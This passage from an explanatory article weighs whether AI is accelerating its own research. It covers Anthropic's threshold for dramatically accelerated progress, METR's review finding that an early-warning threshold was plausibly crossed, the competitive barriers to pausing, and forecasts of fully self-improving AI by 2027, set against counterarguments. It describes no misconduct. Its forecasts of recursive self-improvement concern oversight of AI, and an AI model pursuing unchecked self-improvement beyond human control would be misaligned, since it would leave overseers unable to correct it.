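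Delays are longer outside computing. An AI system can test a change to a program in seconds, but a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Progress could therefore speed up in programming and mathematics while medicine advances much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. AI research could also accelerate in this way, because most of its experiments run on computers.

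### Decisions to stop

Even if all the technical conditions for acceleration were met, companies and governments could choose to break the AI feedback loop, as parents broke the population loop by having fewer children.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company crosses when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it might soon cross this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

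Competition makes it hard for AI companies to stop, because a company that pauses alone may lose its lead, whereas parents who have fewer children do not lose much to their neighbours. Anthropic has said that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, but Tom's Hardware sees no chance of that happening.

Chan and colleagues discuss options for governments, including requiring a pause or limiting how much capabilities may rise within a given period. Local opposition to data centers can slow the loop indirectly by restricting computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that this opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026.

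### Rapid acceleration or slow adoption

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks fully self-improving AI could be less than a year away and sees no clear bottleneck. He cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's measure, in which Claude leads most of the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of the year.

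Recent surprises are a reason to take these forecasts seriously. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In August 2025, METR asked experts and forecasters with strong records whether the growth of effective compute, which combines software efficiency with training compute, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance, and the forecasters gave it 8 percent. METR's finding at Anthropic falls short of a tripling, but it came three years before the deadline.

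The extrapolations are still weaker than the evidence that progress has sped up. A share of research that rises from 1 to 26 percent in a few months can't keep multiplying at that rate, and the last tasks to be automated will probably be the hardest. Mowshowitz himself notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so the public can't judge how thoroughly METR ruled them out. Cunningham and Whitfill's more cautious note for METR lists several ways an acceleration could fade, finds none of them decisive, and concludes that a long and rapid one can't be ruled out.

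In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on changes in capability. They expect models to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work.

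Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives that fits their view of AI's effects. Nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. But slow adoption elsewhere would not necessarily slow AI research, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready.
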